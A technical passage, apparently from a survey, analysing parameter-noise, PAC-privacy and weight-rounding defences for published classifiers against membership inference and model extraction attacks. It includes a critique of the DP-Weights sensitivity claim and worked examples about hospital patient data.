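A patient's record also affects training indirectly, because once it has shifted the weights, the program computes every later gradient from different weights. DP-SGD accounts for this by treating the noisy weights after each step as published. An attacker who knows the current weights can learn more only from the next noisy sum, and clipping limits how much one record can change that sum. The composition rules then combine the privacy losses from all the steps. Xiao and Devadas explain that the noise per step has to grow roughly with the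 square root of the number of steps to keep the same overall guarantee.

The final weights are differentially private, so the hospital can publish them or answer unlimited queries with them. But it has to choose the noise level before training, and Zhu and colleagues note that acceptable accuracy usually requires a large epsilon.

Training can also apply noise to the network's scores. The last layer of a classifier usually outputs positive scores that add up to 1, so two sets of scores can differ by only a limited amount, whatever the network's architecture. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) uses this limit to calibrate random changes to the scores during training. The method protects the training inputs but treats the labels as public, so it would not suit the hospital, whose labels record who developed heart disease.

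### A claimed guarantee for noise added afterwards

Zagardo (2024), in *Too Good to be True?*, proposes DP-Weights as a way to avoid retraining. The owner trains once with clipped gradients but no noise, then adds Gaussian noise to the finished weights. If the noise turns out to be too strong or too weak, the owner can go back to the clean weights and choose another level. Zagardo gives the sensitivity as

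$$\Delta W = \frac{E\,\eta\,C}{N B},$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs, or complete passes through the data, and $N$ is the number of records.

This figure is too small even for a record's direct effect. The record appears in one batch per epoch, where the program averages $B$ clipped gradients. It therefore contributes at most $C/B$ to the average and can move the weights by up to $\eta C/B$. Over $E$ epochs, its direct effect can reach $E\eta C/B$, which is $N$ times Zagardo's figure. A larger dataset does not reduce this effect, because each record is still used once per epoch.

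The formula also leaves out the indirect effects. If clipping is the only limit, the gradients in two training runs may point in opposite directions at every step, which can move the weights $2\eta C$ further apart each time. Over $EN/B$ steps, the final weights could differ by $2E\eta CN/B$.

Zagardo's experiments used $E=10$, $\eta=0.00005$, $C=1$, $N=1{,}000$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$. Assuming plain gradient steps, a batch size of 5 and $\epsilon=1$, the standard Gaussian formula gives the following figures.

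| Assumed effect of one record | Largest change in the weights | Noise needed per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Zagardo's formula | 0.0000001 | 0.00000053 |
| Direct effect only | 0.0001 | 0.00053 |
| Direct and indirect effects, limited only by clipping | 0.2 | 1.06 |

DP-Weights actually adds noise of about 0.00976 per weight, because Zagardo includes a second term:

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta W}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)} + \frac{0.009760}{\varepsilon^{0.078008}} .$$

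The second term supplies more than 99.99% of the noise in this example. Zagardo fitted it to data so that DP-Weights would harm the model's text predictions about as much as DP-SGD does at the same epsilon. Equal harm does not imply equal privacy, since noise can spoil a model's predictions without hiding any particular record well. The noise also falls by only 42% when epsilon rises from 1 to 1,000, even though that change gives up practically all formal protection.

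The fitted noise happens to be about 18 times what the direct effect requires. It would give the promised guarantee at an epsilon of 1 if no record could move the weights by more than 0.0018 in total. That may be true of some training runs, but the clipping argument allows a change of 0.2, more than 100 times larger, and Zagardo gives no argument for a smaller limit. Covering a change of 0.2 would take noise of 1.06 per weight, which would overwhelm the weights of a typical network.

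### What the appendix proves

Zagardo's appendix states the sensitivity formula without deriving it. It first describes sensitivity as the largest change in any single weight, and later as the length of the change in the whole weight vector. These can be very different. If each of a million weights changes by the same amount, the second measure is 1,000 times the first.

The appendix also claims extra privacy on the grounds that each batch is a small random sample of the data. Sampling does improve privacy in DP-SGD, because a record has no direct effect on the batches it misses. But DP-Weights adds noise only once, after every record has been used in all ten epochs, so no record gains privacy from being left out of a batch.

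Zagardo offers two further checks. The first is a simulation that draws noise around two values $\Delta W$ apart and finds no violations of the privacy condition. The second uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. Both assume that the two sets of weights differ by $\Delta W$, which is the point in dispute. The published procedure also uses Z3 only to look for some values that satisfy the privacy condition, whereas a proof would have to show that no values violate it.

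### The test on GPT-2

Zagardo tested the method on GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next piece of text and so works like a classifier with a very large number of classes. The training data were 1,000 records from a public collection, and the next 1,000 served as non-members. The attack compared the model's confidence on each record with a single threshold, halfway between the averages for members and non-members.

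The table gives the attack's AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher confidence score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The number after the slash is the model's perplexity on non-members, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. Results for the two protected models are averages over epsilons from 1 to 1,000.

| Batch size | No protection | DP-Weights | DP-SGD |
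|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 / 4.0 | 0.83 / 7.9 | 0.69 / 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.84 / 3.8 | 0.71 / 7.7 | 0.60 / 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.50 / 3.5 | 0.54 / 9.9 | 0.49 / 7.6 |
| 100 | 0.48 / 3.7 | 0.52 / 10.2 | 0.49 / 12.5 |

At batch sizes of 5 and 10, adding noise to the finished weights weakened the attack, but DP-SGD weakened it more and left a much better model. At 50 and 100, the attack failed even without protection, so those results are not evidence that either defence works. Zagardo concludes that the two methods perform similarly, largely from comparisons that pool all four batch sizes. But even in the pooled data, the attack's AUC was significantly lower against DP-SGD. Zagardo acknowledges that the formula does not handle batch size correctly and warns that DP-Weights may not protect as well as other differentially private methods.

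Zagardo also probably scored the attack on only ten members and ten non-members, since every attack accuracy for the unprotected models is a multiple of 5% and every share of members found is a multiple of 10%. A test that small cannot measure how many members an attacker would find while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. Using a single threshold is also a weak attack at such low false-positive rates.

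In an earlier paper, *Private Deep Neural Network Models Publishing for Machine Learning as a Service*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2020) train many networks on the same private data, estimate how each weight is distributed across them, and publish a new network with weights sampled from those distributions. They report that membership inference accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 60%. They also prove differential privacy, but the neighbouring datasets in their proof are collections of trained networks that differ in one network. Each private record was used to train all of those networks, so the epsilon does not limit what the published weights reveal about that record.

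### The conditions in recent proofs

Recent work that draws noise only once still relies on convexity. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* proves a guarantee for objective noise when training stops before reaching the exact minimum, but only for a strongly convex objective whose gradient and curvature do not change too abruptly. Liu and colleagues apply parameter noise to convex training and treat deep networks as a separate case. According to *Q-ShiftDP* (2026), parameter noise and objective noise generally require strong convexity and training that reaches the global minimum, so adding noise to the gradients remains the most practical option for deep networks.

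*Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) studies a middle case between DP-SGD and parameter noise, in which training adds noise at every step but the owner publishes only the final weights. An attacker who never sees the intermediate weights should learn less, because later noise can blur the effect of earlier steps. The paper proves bounds for this case, but again for convex losses and with the weights confined to a bounded region. Suitably small gradient steps do not push two training runs apart on a smooth convex loss, but they can on a non-convex one, as the toy model shows.

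A hospital can sometimes restore convexity by taking a network that others trained on public data, freezing all the layers except the last, and fitting the last layer to its own patients with regularisation. The frozen layers turn each patient's record into a fixed list of numbers, and for two classes the last layer is logistic regression on that list. The linear proof applies once the hospital scales each list, treated as a vector, to length at most 1. But the earlier layers cannot adapt to the hospital's data.

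### Measuring the variation instead

PAC privacy, short for "probably approximately correct" privacy, works for deep networks because it gives up the worst-case limit on a single record. Xiao and Devadas assume that the owner has a pool of records and trains on a secret random part of it, for example by including each record with probability one half. To set the noise, the owner

1. draws many random subsets of the pool and trains a network on each,
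2. measures how much the weights vary between these networks, and in which directions,
3. draws one more subset in secret, trains on it, adds noise scaled to the measured variation, and publishes the result.

The attacker knows the pool, the selection rule and the training program, but not the secret subset. The owner sets a budget $I$ for the mutual information between the subset and the published weights, which is the average amount that seeing the weights reduces uncertainty about the subset. If an attacker would succeed with probability $p$ without seeing the weights and $a$ after seeing them, then

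$$a\ln\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p} \le I .$$

For membership inference, $p$ is one half, so a budget of 0.25 limits attack accuracy to 83.8%, and a budget of about 0.001 limits it to 52.2%. A budget of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) or more sets no limit, because that much information is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

The noise theorem works with the directions in which the weights vary independently in the statistical sense of having no correlation. Let $v_i$ be the variance of the weights in direction $i$. The owner adds Gaussian noise in that direction with variance

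$$s_i = \frac{\sqrt{v_i}\,\sum_j \sqrt{v_j}}{2I} .$$

Xiao and Devadas prove that the mutual information is at most $\frac12\sum_i \ln(1+v_i/s_i)$. Since $\ln(1+x)\le x$, this bound is at most $\frac12\sum_i v_i/s_i$, which equals $I$ when the $s_i$ follow the formula. The theorem holds however the training program works, including for non-convex losses. If training on different subsets reaches distant minima, the measured variances and the noise are both large.

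### The cost of a million parameters

The noise needed depends on how many directions the weights vary in. Suppose there are $d$ directions, all with the same variance $v$. The formula then gives

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{v}\cdot d\sqrt{v}}{2I} = \frac{d}{2I}\,v .$$

With a budget of 0.25, the noise variance is $2d$ times the natural variance. For a million parameters, the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter is about 1,400 times that parameter's natural standard deviation. For ten numbers the factor is only 4.5, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues add the noise to a classifier's answers instead of its weights.

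Real weights may vary mostly in a few directions, which would make the required noise much smaller. Xiao and Devadas trained a network with 24,790 weights on random halves of a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. A budget of 1 required noise with an average length of 3.7, which lowered accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.5%. But that budget is too loose to limit a membership guess that starts at 50%. A budget of 0.25 would double the length of the noise, and a budget of about 0.001 would multiply it by 32. Xiao and Devadas did not report accuracy at either of these budgets.

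Measuring the variation takes a lot of computation too. In Xiao and Devadas's proof, the number of training runs needed to estimate every direction accurately grows with the number of weights. They also give a procedure that takes less computation and measures only the distances between trained models, but it adds the same noise in every direction. When they compared the two procedures on the average of a set of images, the second needed 14 times as much noise.

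Zhu and colleagues save computation by choosing the secret subset from only 128 prepared subsets, with each record in half of them. If the hospital did the same before publishing its weights, 128 training runs would measure the variation exactly. The weights could vary in at most 127 directions, and if they varied equally in all of them, the noise in each direction would be about 16 times the natural variation. That is far less than 1,400 times, but the noise would still be much larger than the difference between two networks trained on different halves of the patients.

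The formula often adds more noise than the budget requires. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves that the formula's information bound is exact only when the noisy result is Gaussian, and proposes ways to use the rest of the budget. The factors of 1,400 and 16 therefore apply to this noise rule and are not a minimum for every method.

### What PAC privacy assumes

The guarantee protects the choice of subset, so the hospital must leave some of its records out of training and keep secret which ones. Training on all 25,000 patients would leave no random choice to hide. The basic form of the noise theorem also requires the hospital to fix the other sources of randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. The hospital may publish these settings, because the guarantee relies only on the secrecy of the subset.

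This assumption does not fit the cancer hospital well. PAC privacy in this form assumes that the attacker already knows the pool, and everyone in the hospital's pool has had cancer. PAC privacy limits how well an insurer can tell which patients the hospital selected for training, but not what the weights reveal about who was a patient at all. A wider pool that included people without cancer would help, but the hospital would need their records too.

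Customers also have to trust that the owner added the noise. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) presents cryptographic proofs that a cloud server calculated and applied PAC noise correctly, without disclosing the private data. The paper demonstrates the proofs on simpler methods, including support vector machines (another kind of classifier), but not on deep networks.

PAC privacy guarantees more than differential privacy in one respect, because the same information budget covers any attempt to infer something about the secret subset, including attempts to identify many members at once. Its guarantee, like that of differential privacy, still holds after post-processing.

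Its protection for an individual can be weaker, because the budget limits an average over the random choice of subset. A budget of 0.25 caps attack accuracy at the same level as differential privacy with an epsilon of about 1.6. With that epsilon and a delta of zero, an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 0.5% of members. The information budget alone would allow a release that identified a particular patient with certainty in 56% of the cases where that patient was a member, and never falsely identified the patient as a member. Gaussian noise would not allow such certainty, but the hospital would need a separate calculation to show how far the noise limits confident identifications.

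## Measured effects on membership inference and accuracy

The proof for linear classifiers sets an upper limit on what the best possible attacker could learn. The hospital also needs experiments to show how much a real attack learns and how much the noise lowers accuracy. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups measured both on simple classifiers, using attacks that are weak by current standards. For deep networks, the closest evidence comes from a 2025 study of rounding trained weights instead of adding random noise to them.

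### Logistic regression on three datasets

Jarin and Eshete trained logistic regression on three datasets and tried noise in all five places, from the training data to the classifier's answers. The first dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The second lists patients' age, sex, tobacco use and existing illnesses, and the classifier predicts who has COVID-19. The third describes loans made through the company LendingClub, which the classifier sorts into seven grades. They used the black-box attack of Shokri and colleagues with ten shadow models, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) made the final guess about membership.

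On CIFAR-10, the attacker's advantage was 0.12 against the clean model and 0 against the model with parameter noise at every epsilon up to 100. But parameter noise also reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 19% or less at every epsilon under 1,000, where random guessing gives 10%. No other kind of noise reduced accuracy as much in that range. Objective noise reduced accuracy by at most a quarter of the clean model's and still kept the attacker's advantage to about 0.01.

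The attack's advantage of 0 is also a little suspicious. At epsilons up to 100, the attack correctly identified none of the 15,000 training pictures. With an advantage of 0, it cannot have flagged any non-members either, so it labelled every picture a non-member. An attack trained on clean shadow models could fail this way simply because the noisy scores are unlike any it was trained on. A real attacker would notice this and retrain the attack on noisy shadow models.

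The other two datasets are poor tests of protection, because the attack barely worked on them at any noise level. On the COVID-19 data the advantage was about 0.01 even at an epsilon of 10,000, where the noise is negligible. If the test used all 5,000 training records and 5,000 other records, chance alone would produce differences of about that size. On the loan data the advantage was about 0.007 and followed no pattern.

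For these datasets, Jarin and Eshete report the share of the clean model's accuracy that the noise removes. At an epsilon of 1, the results for the COVID-19 data were as follows.

| Noise added to | Relative accuracy loss | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean model) | 0 | 66.1% |
| Gradients | 0.129 | 57.6% |
| Training objective | 0.145 | 56.5% |
| Parameters | 0.201 | 52.8% |

Weak regularisation explains much of the difference. Jarin and Eshete set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 throughout, so the sensitivity $2/(n\lambda)$ is 4 for 5,000 records. At their delta of 0.0001, the standard Gaussian formula gives noise of about 17 per weight. For a patient whose scaled measurements have length 1, this typically shifts the log-odds by 17, which turns an even chance into near certainty either way. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the shift would be only 0.17. Objective noise and gradient noise depend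 on $2/n$ rather than $2/(n\lambda)$, so the small $\lambda$ puts parameter noise in particular at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would choose the best $\lambda$ for each method, although stronger regularisation also reduces accuracy.

Weak regularisation does not fully explain the CIFAR-10 result. At an epsilon of 100, the same formula gives noise of only 0.065 per weight, which would hardly affect the scores for a picture scaled to length 1. But an unscaled picture made of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1 has a length of roughly 30, so the same noise would shift the score for each class by about 2. If the pictures were not scaled, this shift could account for the damage, and the true privacy guarantee was also much weaker than the stated epsilon implies.

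### Naive Bayes and the timing of the noise

Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Not one but many Tradeoffs*. In their experiments, adding noise later in the process reduced accuracy less at the same epsilon. But naive Bayes was the only classifier whose parameters they added noise to, and it works quite differently from logistic regression.

For each class, naive Bayes stores the mean and standard deviation of every measurement. The hospital's model might store a mean blood pressure of 145 for patients who developed heart disease and 128 for the others. The classifier checks how well a new patient's measurements fit each class, treating the measurements as independent, and picks the better fit. The owner adds noise to the stored means and standard deviations to protect the training data.

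One patient has little effect on an average. Suppose blood pressures range over 100 units and 2,500 patients developed heart disease. Replacing one of them changes their mean blood pressure by at most 0.04 units. If the hospital divides an epsilon of 1 equally among the means and standard deviations of 20 measurements, the typical noise on this mean is about 1.6 units, which would do little harm. The noise does not depend on $\lambda$, so the hospital does not have to choose between weak regularisation and small noise.

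Zhao and colleagues trained on samples of 10,000 records from collections of photographs, shopping histories and film ratings, with 2 to 100 classes. The table shows what fraction of its noiseless accuracy naive Bayes lost with noise added to its parameters.

| Epsilon | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 73% |
| 10 | 4% | 14% |
| 100 | 14% gain | 14% gain |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gains arose because a little noise helped the model generalise. Their attack labelled a record a member if the model's highest score exceeded a threshold that was the same for every class. The attacker's advantage was near zero up to an epsilon of about 1 and rose after that, so the model became vulnerable over roughly the same range as it became useful. The owner needed an epsilon between about 7 and 22, depending on the number of classes, to lose no more than a tenth of the accuracy.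 At an epsilon of 7.3, the general formula offers no real protection, because it caps attack accuracy only at 99.9%.

Selvarathnam, Ragel and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy vs Utility analysis when applying Differential Privacy on Machine Learning Classifiers*, extended this work to logistic regression and random forests, using the same kind of confidence attack. They also concluded that noise reduces accuracy less when it is added later. But their description of the software shows that the logistic regression they list under parameter noise adds noise to the objective instead. Only their naive Bayes results come from noise added to the parameters, so their study does not contradict Jarin and Eshete on logistic regression.

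The baseline also differs between the studies. Zhao et al. and Selvarathnam et al. compared noise added at later stages mainly with noise added to every value of every training record. They divided epsilon by the number of values per record, so for a shopping history with 599 yes-or-no entries, an epsilon of 1 means adding noise of typical size 599 to entries that are either 0 or 1. Almost any other method would reduce accuracy less. For logistic regression, Jarin and Eshete used a less noisy method, in which the noise on each record shrinks as the dataset grows.

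Comparing methods at the same epsilon can mislead, because epsilon is an upper limit on leakage and some methods stay much further below it than others. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, naive Bayes with parameter noise lost less accuracy at a given epsilon than naive Bayes with noisy training data, but it leaked up to ten times as much. A hospital choosing between them would do better to compare accuracy at the same measured leakage, provided it measures leakage with a strong attack.

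### Rounding the weights of a deep network

Jarin and Eshete left parameter noise out of their tests on neural networks because they had found no reproducible method for it. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied a related change, rounding the weights after training. Like fixed noise, rounding changes the finished model once. Owners often do it to save memory and computation. A weight normally uses 32 bits. With 4 bits it must take one of 16 values, with 2 bits one of four, and with "1.58 bits" one of three, since $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$.

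Rounding can change a layer's weights substantially. If the weights follow a bell curve, the typical error is at least 10% of their standard deviation when they are rounded to 16 values, 34% with four values and 44% with three.

Zhang and colleagues used the likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA, with 64 shadow models, and every record was in the training data of exactly half of them. If the model under attack has loss $x$ on the target record, LiRA computes

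$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(x;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2)}{\mathcal N(x;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2)} ,$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of a bell curve at $x$. The means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ come from the shadow models trained with and without the record. A high ratio suggests that the record is a member. In this version of the attack, a single variance $\sigma^2$ averaged over the shadow models replaces separate estimates, which would be unreliable with so few models.

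Most of the experiments used ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The rounding method was AdaRound, which rounds each weight up or down so that the layer's outputs change as little as possible.

| Bits per weight | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.65% | 70.2% |
| 4 | About the same | About the same |
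| 2 | 21.96% | Slightly lower |
| 1.58 | 0.31% | 62.4% |

Small changes to the weights gave no protection. On CIFAR-10, the attack found 7.76% of members at full precision and 7.90% after AdaRound reduced the weights to 4 bits. On CIFAR-100, leakage fell sharply only when each weight was limited to three possible values, which also lowered the model's accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

Accuracy fell much more on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where rounding to 1.58 bits with AdaRound cut it from 58% to 33%. At full precision, the attack found 53% of members. When Zhang and colleagues kept the last layer at 8 bits, accuracy fell by only 5.6 percentage points, but some of the leakage came back.

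Random noise of the same size would probably reduce accuracy more. AdaRound uses 1,024 training records to pick errors that largely cancel out in a layer's outputs, whereas Gaussian noise perturbs every combination of weights alike. The table therefore shows that a large change to a trained model's weights can defeat this version of LiRA, but it probably understates how much accuracy would be lost in getting the same protection from plain noise.

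Another rounding method, BRECQ, kept an accuracy of 67.6% on CIFAR-100 with three values per weight, but over 100 runs its models fell into two groups, one of which leaked far more than the other. A hospital deploys one model, so low average leakage would not protect its patients if that model were in the leakier group. Fixed noise carries a similar risk, because the hospital draws it only once.

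Rounding alone does not guarantee privacy. Suppose a weight with no added noise lies just below the point at which it would round up. Replacing one patient could push it over that point, and the rounded weight would jump by a full step. If the starting weights and the order of training were fixed, the original dataset would always give the lower value and the changed dataset would always give the higher one. Differential privacy requires each value to have a similar probability under both datasets, which takes randomness. The hospital could round weights that already had enough noise for a guarantee, and the guarantee would still hold under the post-processing rule. That rule would not cover AdaRound if it used the patients' records again.

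### Weights that matter for both privacy and accuracy

Rounding and ordinary parameter noise alter all the weights, including those that leak nothing. Fang and Kim (2026), in *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, found that the vulnerability is concentrated in a very small fraction of the weights, but that most of those weights are also important for accuracy. Adding noise only to the weights that leak is therefore likely to reduce accuracy too.

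This finding makes selective noise less promising. Noise on the critical weights would reduce leakage but also make predictions less accurate, and noise on the remaining weights would do little for privacy. The finding fits the rounding results, where substantial protection came with a loss of accuracy.

Fang and Kim therefore keep the critical weights but rewind them to earlier values and then retrain them. According to AlphaGalileo's *New Approach Finds Privacy Vulnerability and Performance Are Intertwined*, a press release about the work, they compared this defence with four others under two state-of-the-art attacks and found that it balanced privacy and accuracy better. According to the abstract, it was more resistant "in most cases", but not all. The hospital would also have to train the model further, losing the main convenience of parameter noise. Because Fang and Kim tested their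 defence against particular attacks, their results do not establish a limit on what a different attack might reveal.

### What the parameter file adds

All the attacks described so far use only the model's answers. Attackers may be able to do better if the hospital publishes its weights. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that stochastic gradient descent does not fit the assumptions of a 2019 theorem, which stated that the loss on a record was enough for the best possible membership test. The theorem assumes that the probability of ending training with particular weights depends only on their training loss. With ordinary training in steps of fixed size, that probability also depends on the gradient and on how sharply the loss curves, and an attacker needs the weights to compute either.

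A simplified version shows why this information is useful. Let $J_0$ be the part of the training objective that does not involve the target record $z$. At the end of training the total gradient is zero, so if $z$ was one of the $n$ records, the gradient of the rest must exactly cancel its contribution:

$$\nabla J_0(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\nabla \ell(w, z).$$

If $z$ was not used, $\nabla J_0(w)$ is zero. An attacker who has the weights and every other training record can compute both sides to check whether $z$ was used. The Inverse Hessian Attack of Suri and colleagues refines this idea for real training, which never reaches an exact minimum. The Hessian matrix describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse converts a gradient into how far a record moves the weights.

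Parameter noise interferes directly with this check. Suppose the hospital releases $w + b$, where $b$ is the noise, and the loss is close to quadratic with Hessian $H$. The attacker's calculation then gives

$$H^{-1}\nabla J_0(w+b) \approx b - \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla \ell(w, z)$$

for a member and just $b$ for a non-member. The attacker has to decide whether a random draw of noise has been shifted by the influence of one record. This is the same comparison of two overlapping bell curves that gave the tighter cap for linear classifiers. With enough noise, even an attacker who knows all the other records can do little better than guess. For a deep network the calculation holds only near one minimum, and the hospital does not know how large the shift could be.

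Suri and colleagues compared their attack with LiRA and a simple loss threshold on clean models. They used small models because computing the Hessian takes a lot of computation. The table gives the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Shopping records | Handwritten digits, odd or even | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| LiRA | 0.98% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
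| Inverse Hessian Attack | 7.52% | 0.51% | 0.89% |

Access to the weights made a large difference on the shopping records, the dataset most like a hospital's table of measurements, but little difference on the images. The Inverse Hessian Attack also used all the other training records, so Suri and colleagues tested a black-box attack with the same information on a smaller set of shopping records. The black-box attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the Inverse Hessian Attack, which suggests that access to the weights itself helped. Ordinary LiRA, without that information, reached 0.767.

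Suri and colleagues present their method as a tool for owners to audit their own models, and they warn that it performs much worse without the other training records. An insurer with only one applicant's blood tests could not use it as it stands. One of the five hospitals that pooled their patients' records would already have some of the records it needs, and a larger share of them if the other four hospitals were small.

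*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) recounts earlier work showing that gradients, particularly in later layers, reveal more about membership than outputs do, even for models that generalise well. Access to parameters can therefore help an attacker. Preen and Smith still describe LiRA, a black-box attack, as widely regarded as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability.

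Preen and Smith also looked for signs of leakage in the weights alone. They trained networks of many sizes on images and tables and attacked them with LiRA. Networks with a higher stable rank, a measure of how many directions a layer's weights effectively use, tended to leak more. Stable rank can be computed without data and could help an owner decide which models without added noise to examine first. It would be a poor check on a model with added noise, because independent noise spreads a layer's weights over more directions and tends to raise the stable rank even when it makes membership harder to detect.

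### How weak tests flatter a defence

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, tested gradient noise on logistic regression and neural networks. They reported a "huge gap" between the leakage the formal guarantees allowed and the leakage that the attacks of the time could find. At settings that kept the models accurate, the guarantees were essentially meaningless, but the attacks still found fairly little leakage.

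Better attacks have closed part of that gap, but some of it is real. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed an attacker who knows less than the proofs allow for. This attacker has a pool of records twice the size of the training set but doesn't know which half the owner used. For one standard mechanism and certain populations, an epsilon of 7.5 limits this attacker's accuracy to 52.5%, the same limit that an epsilon of 0.1 gives against an attacker who knows all the other records. At an epsilon of 7.5, the limit for that better-informed attacker is 99.9%.

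Lowy and colleagues found in simulations that the benefit shrinks when the pool contains unusual people. It also depends on what the attacker knows, which the hospital cannot control. An insurer may know little about the other patients, but a former employee may have kept a copy of most of the records. A test that assumes an attacker who knows as little as the insurer can badly underestimate the risk from the employee.

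A weaker attack can make a defence look much better, even when the attacker has the same knowledge. The offline version of LiRA, which needs less computation, uses only shadow models trained without the target record. On TinyImageNet with 2-bit weights, it found almost no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the full version found 9.8% of members after AdaRound and 13.1% after another rounding method.

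A strong attack can also fail because nobody has adapted it to the defence. Zhang and colleagues describe rounding the target model but do not mention rounding the shadow models. If the shadow models kept their full precision, LiRA compared the losses of a heavily rounded network with those of unrounded ones, and this mismatch may explain some of the apparent protection. An attacker who knew the rounding method could round the shadow models too. If the defence were parameter noise, the attacker would add separately drawn noise to each shadow model.

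A simple calculation shows what noise can achieve against an adapted attack. Suppose that including a record in training lowers its loss by $\Delta$ on average, and that the loss otherwise varies between models with standard deviation $s$. Suppose also that the noise adds independent variation with standard deviation $\tau$. If the losses follow bell curves, LiRA's true positive rate for that record at a false positive rate of 0.1% is

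$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}} - 3.09\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| Noise in the loss, $\tau$ | Moderately exposed record, $\Delta = 3s$ | Highly exposed record, $\Delta = 6s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 99.8% |
| $s$ | 17% | 88% |
| $2s$ | 4% | 34% |

Noise that nearly hides the moderately exposed record still leaves the highly exposed one at serious risk. If highly exposed records are rare, the average over all patients will look reassuring. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (2025) follows each record's vulnerability through training and finds that the largest changes occur in the records that are hardest to learn. In a hospital, the highly exposed records could therefore be those of patients with unusual combinations of symptoms. The direction of the change is often clear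 early in training, so the owner could act then, whereas parameter noise is added only after training.

None of these studies tests plain Gaussian noise on a finished deep network with LiRA or a comparably strong attack. Zagardo's experiment on GPT-2 used this kind of noise, but tested it with a single threshold and probably only ten members. Zhang and colleagues used a strong attack, but on rounded weights. These studies therefore don't show how much accuracy a deep network would have to give up for a given level of protection from Gaussian noise.

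The missing experiment would not require an especially large amount of computation, because training the shadow models takes most of the computation in LiRA and parameter noise requires no further training. A researcher who already had 64 clean shadow models could add many different draws of noise to each, repeat the attack at a range of noise levels, and record the accuracy each time. Testing many draws on the target model too would show how often a hospital that draws its noise only once would get an unlucky draw.

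## Model extraction when the noise is fixed in the stored parameters

Fixed noise does very little to stop model extraction. An extractor copies the model that answers its queries, which is the noisy model once the hospital has added its noise. The noise affects the copy's answers just as it affects the answers that paying clinics receive. A few lines of algebra show this for logistic regression. Deep networks are harder to copy exactly, with or without noise.

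### Four queries to a noisy logistic regression

Suppose the hospital's classifier uses only three measurements, with clean weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5. The hospital draws noise of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 once, adds it to the weights, and stores 2.3, −1.2 and 0.6. To keep the example short, assume it adds no noise to the constant. A rival sends the service measurements for four invented patients and converts each score $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

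| Measurements sent | Score returned | Log-odds | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | The constant is −0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.8581 | 1.8 | The first weight is 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1545 | −1.7 | The second weight is −1.7 + 0.5 = −1.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5250 | 0.1 | The third weight is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |

The rival now has the served model, so its predictions will match the service's for every possible patient. The copied weights differ from the clean ones by $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2} = 0.37$, but the clinics' predictions are affected by the same error. For a patient with measurements (0.2, 0, 0.1), the clean model gives a score of 0.49 and predicts no heart disease. The service and the copy both give 0.505 and predict heart disease.

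Tramèr and colleagues ran this equation-solving attack on logistic regressions trained on public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's price. The copies matched the target's label on every input tested, and their scores were off by less than a billionth. Against a model hosted by Amazon, the attack took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, including working out how the service transformed the measurements. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, so copying a model trained on 25 million patients takes no more queries than copying one with the same number of weights trained on 25,000.

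Returning less precise scores helps only a little. If the service rounded the four scores above to two decimals, the rival would recover weights of about 2.30, −1.25 and 0.57, with an error of 0.05. The noise adds a much larger error of 0.37 for everyone. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it but left it far more accurate than attacks that use only labels.

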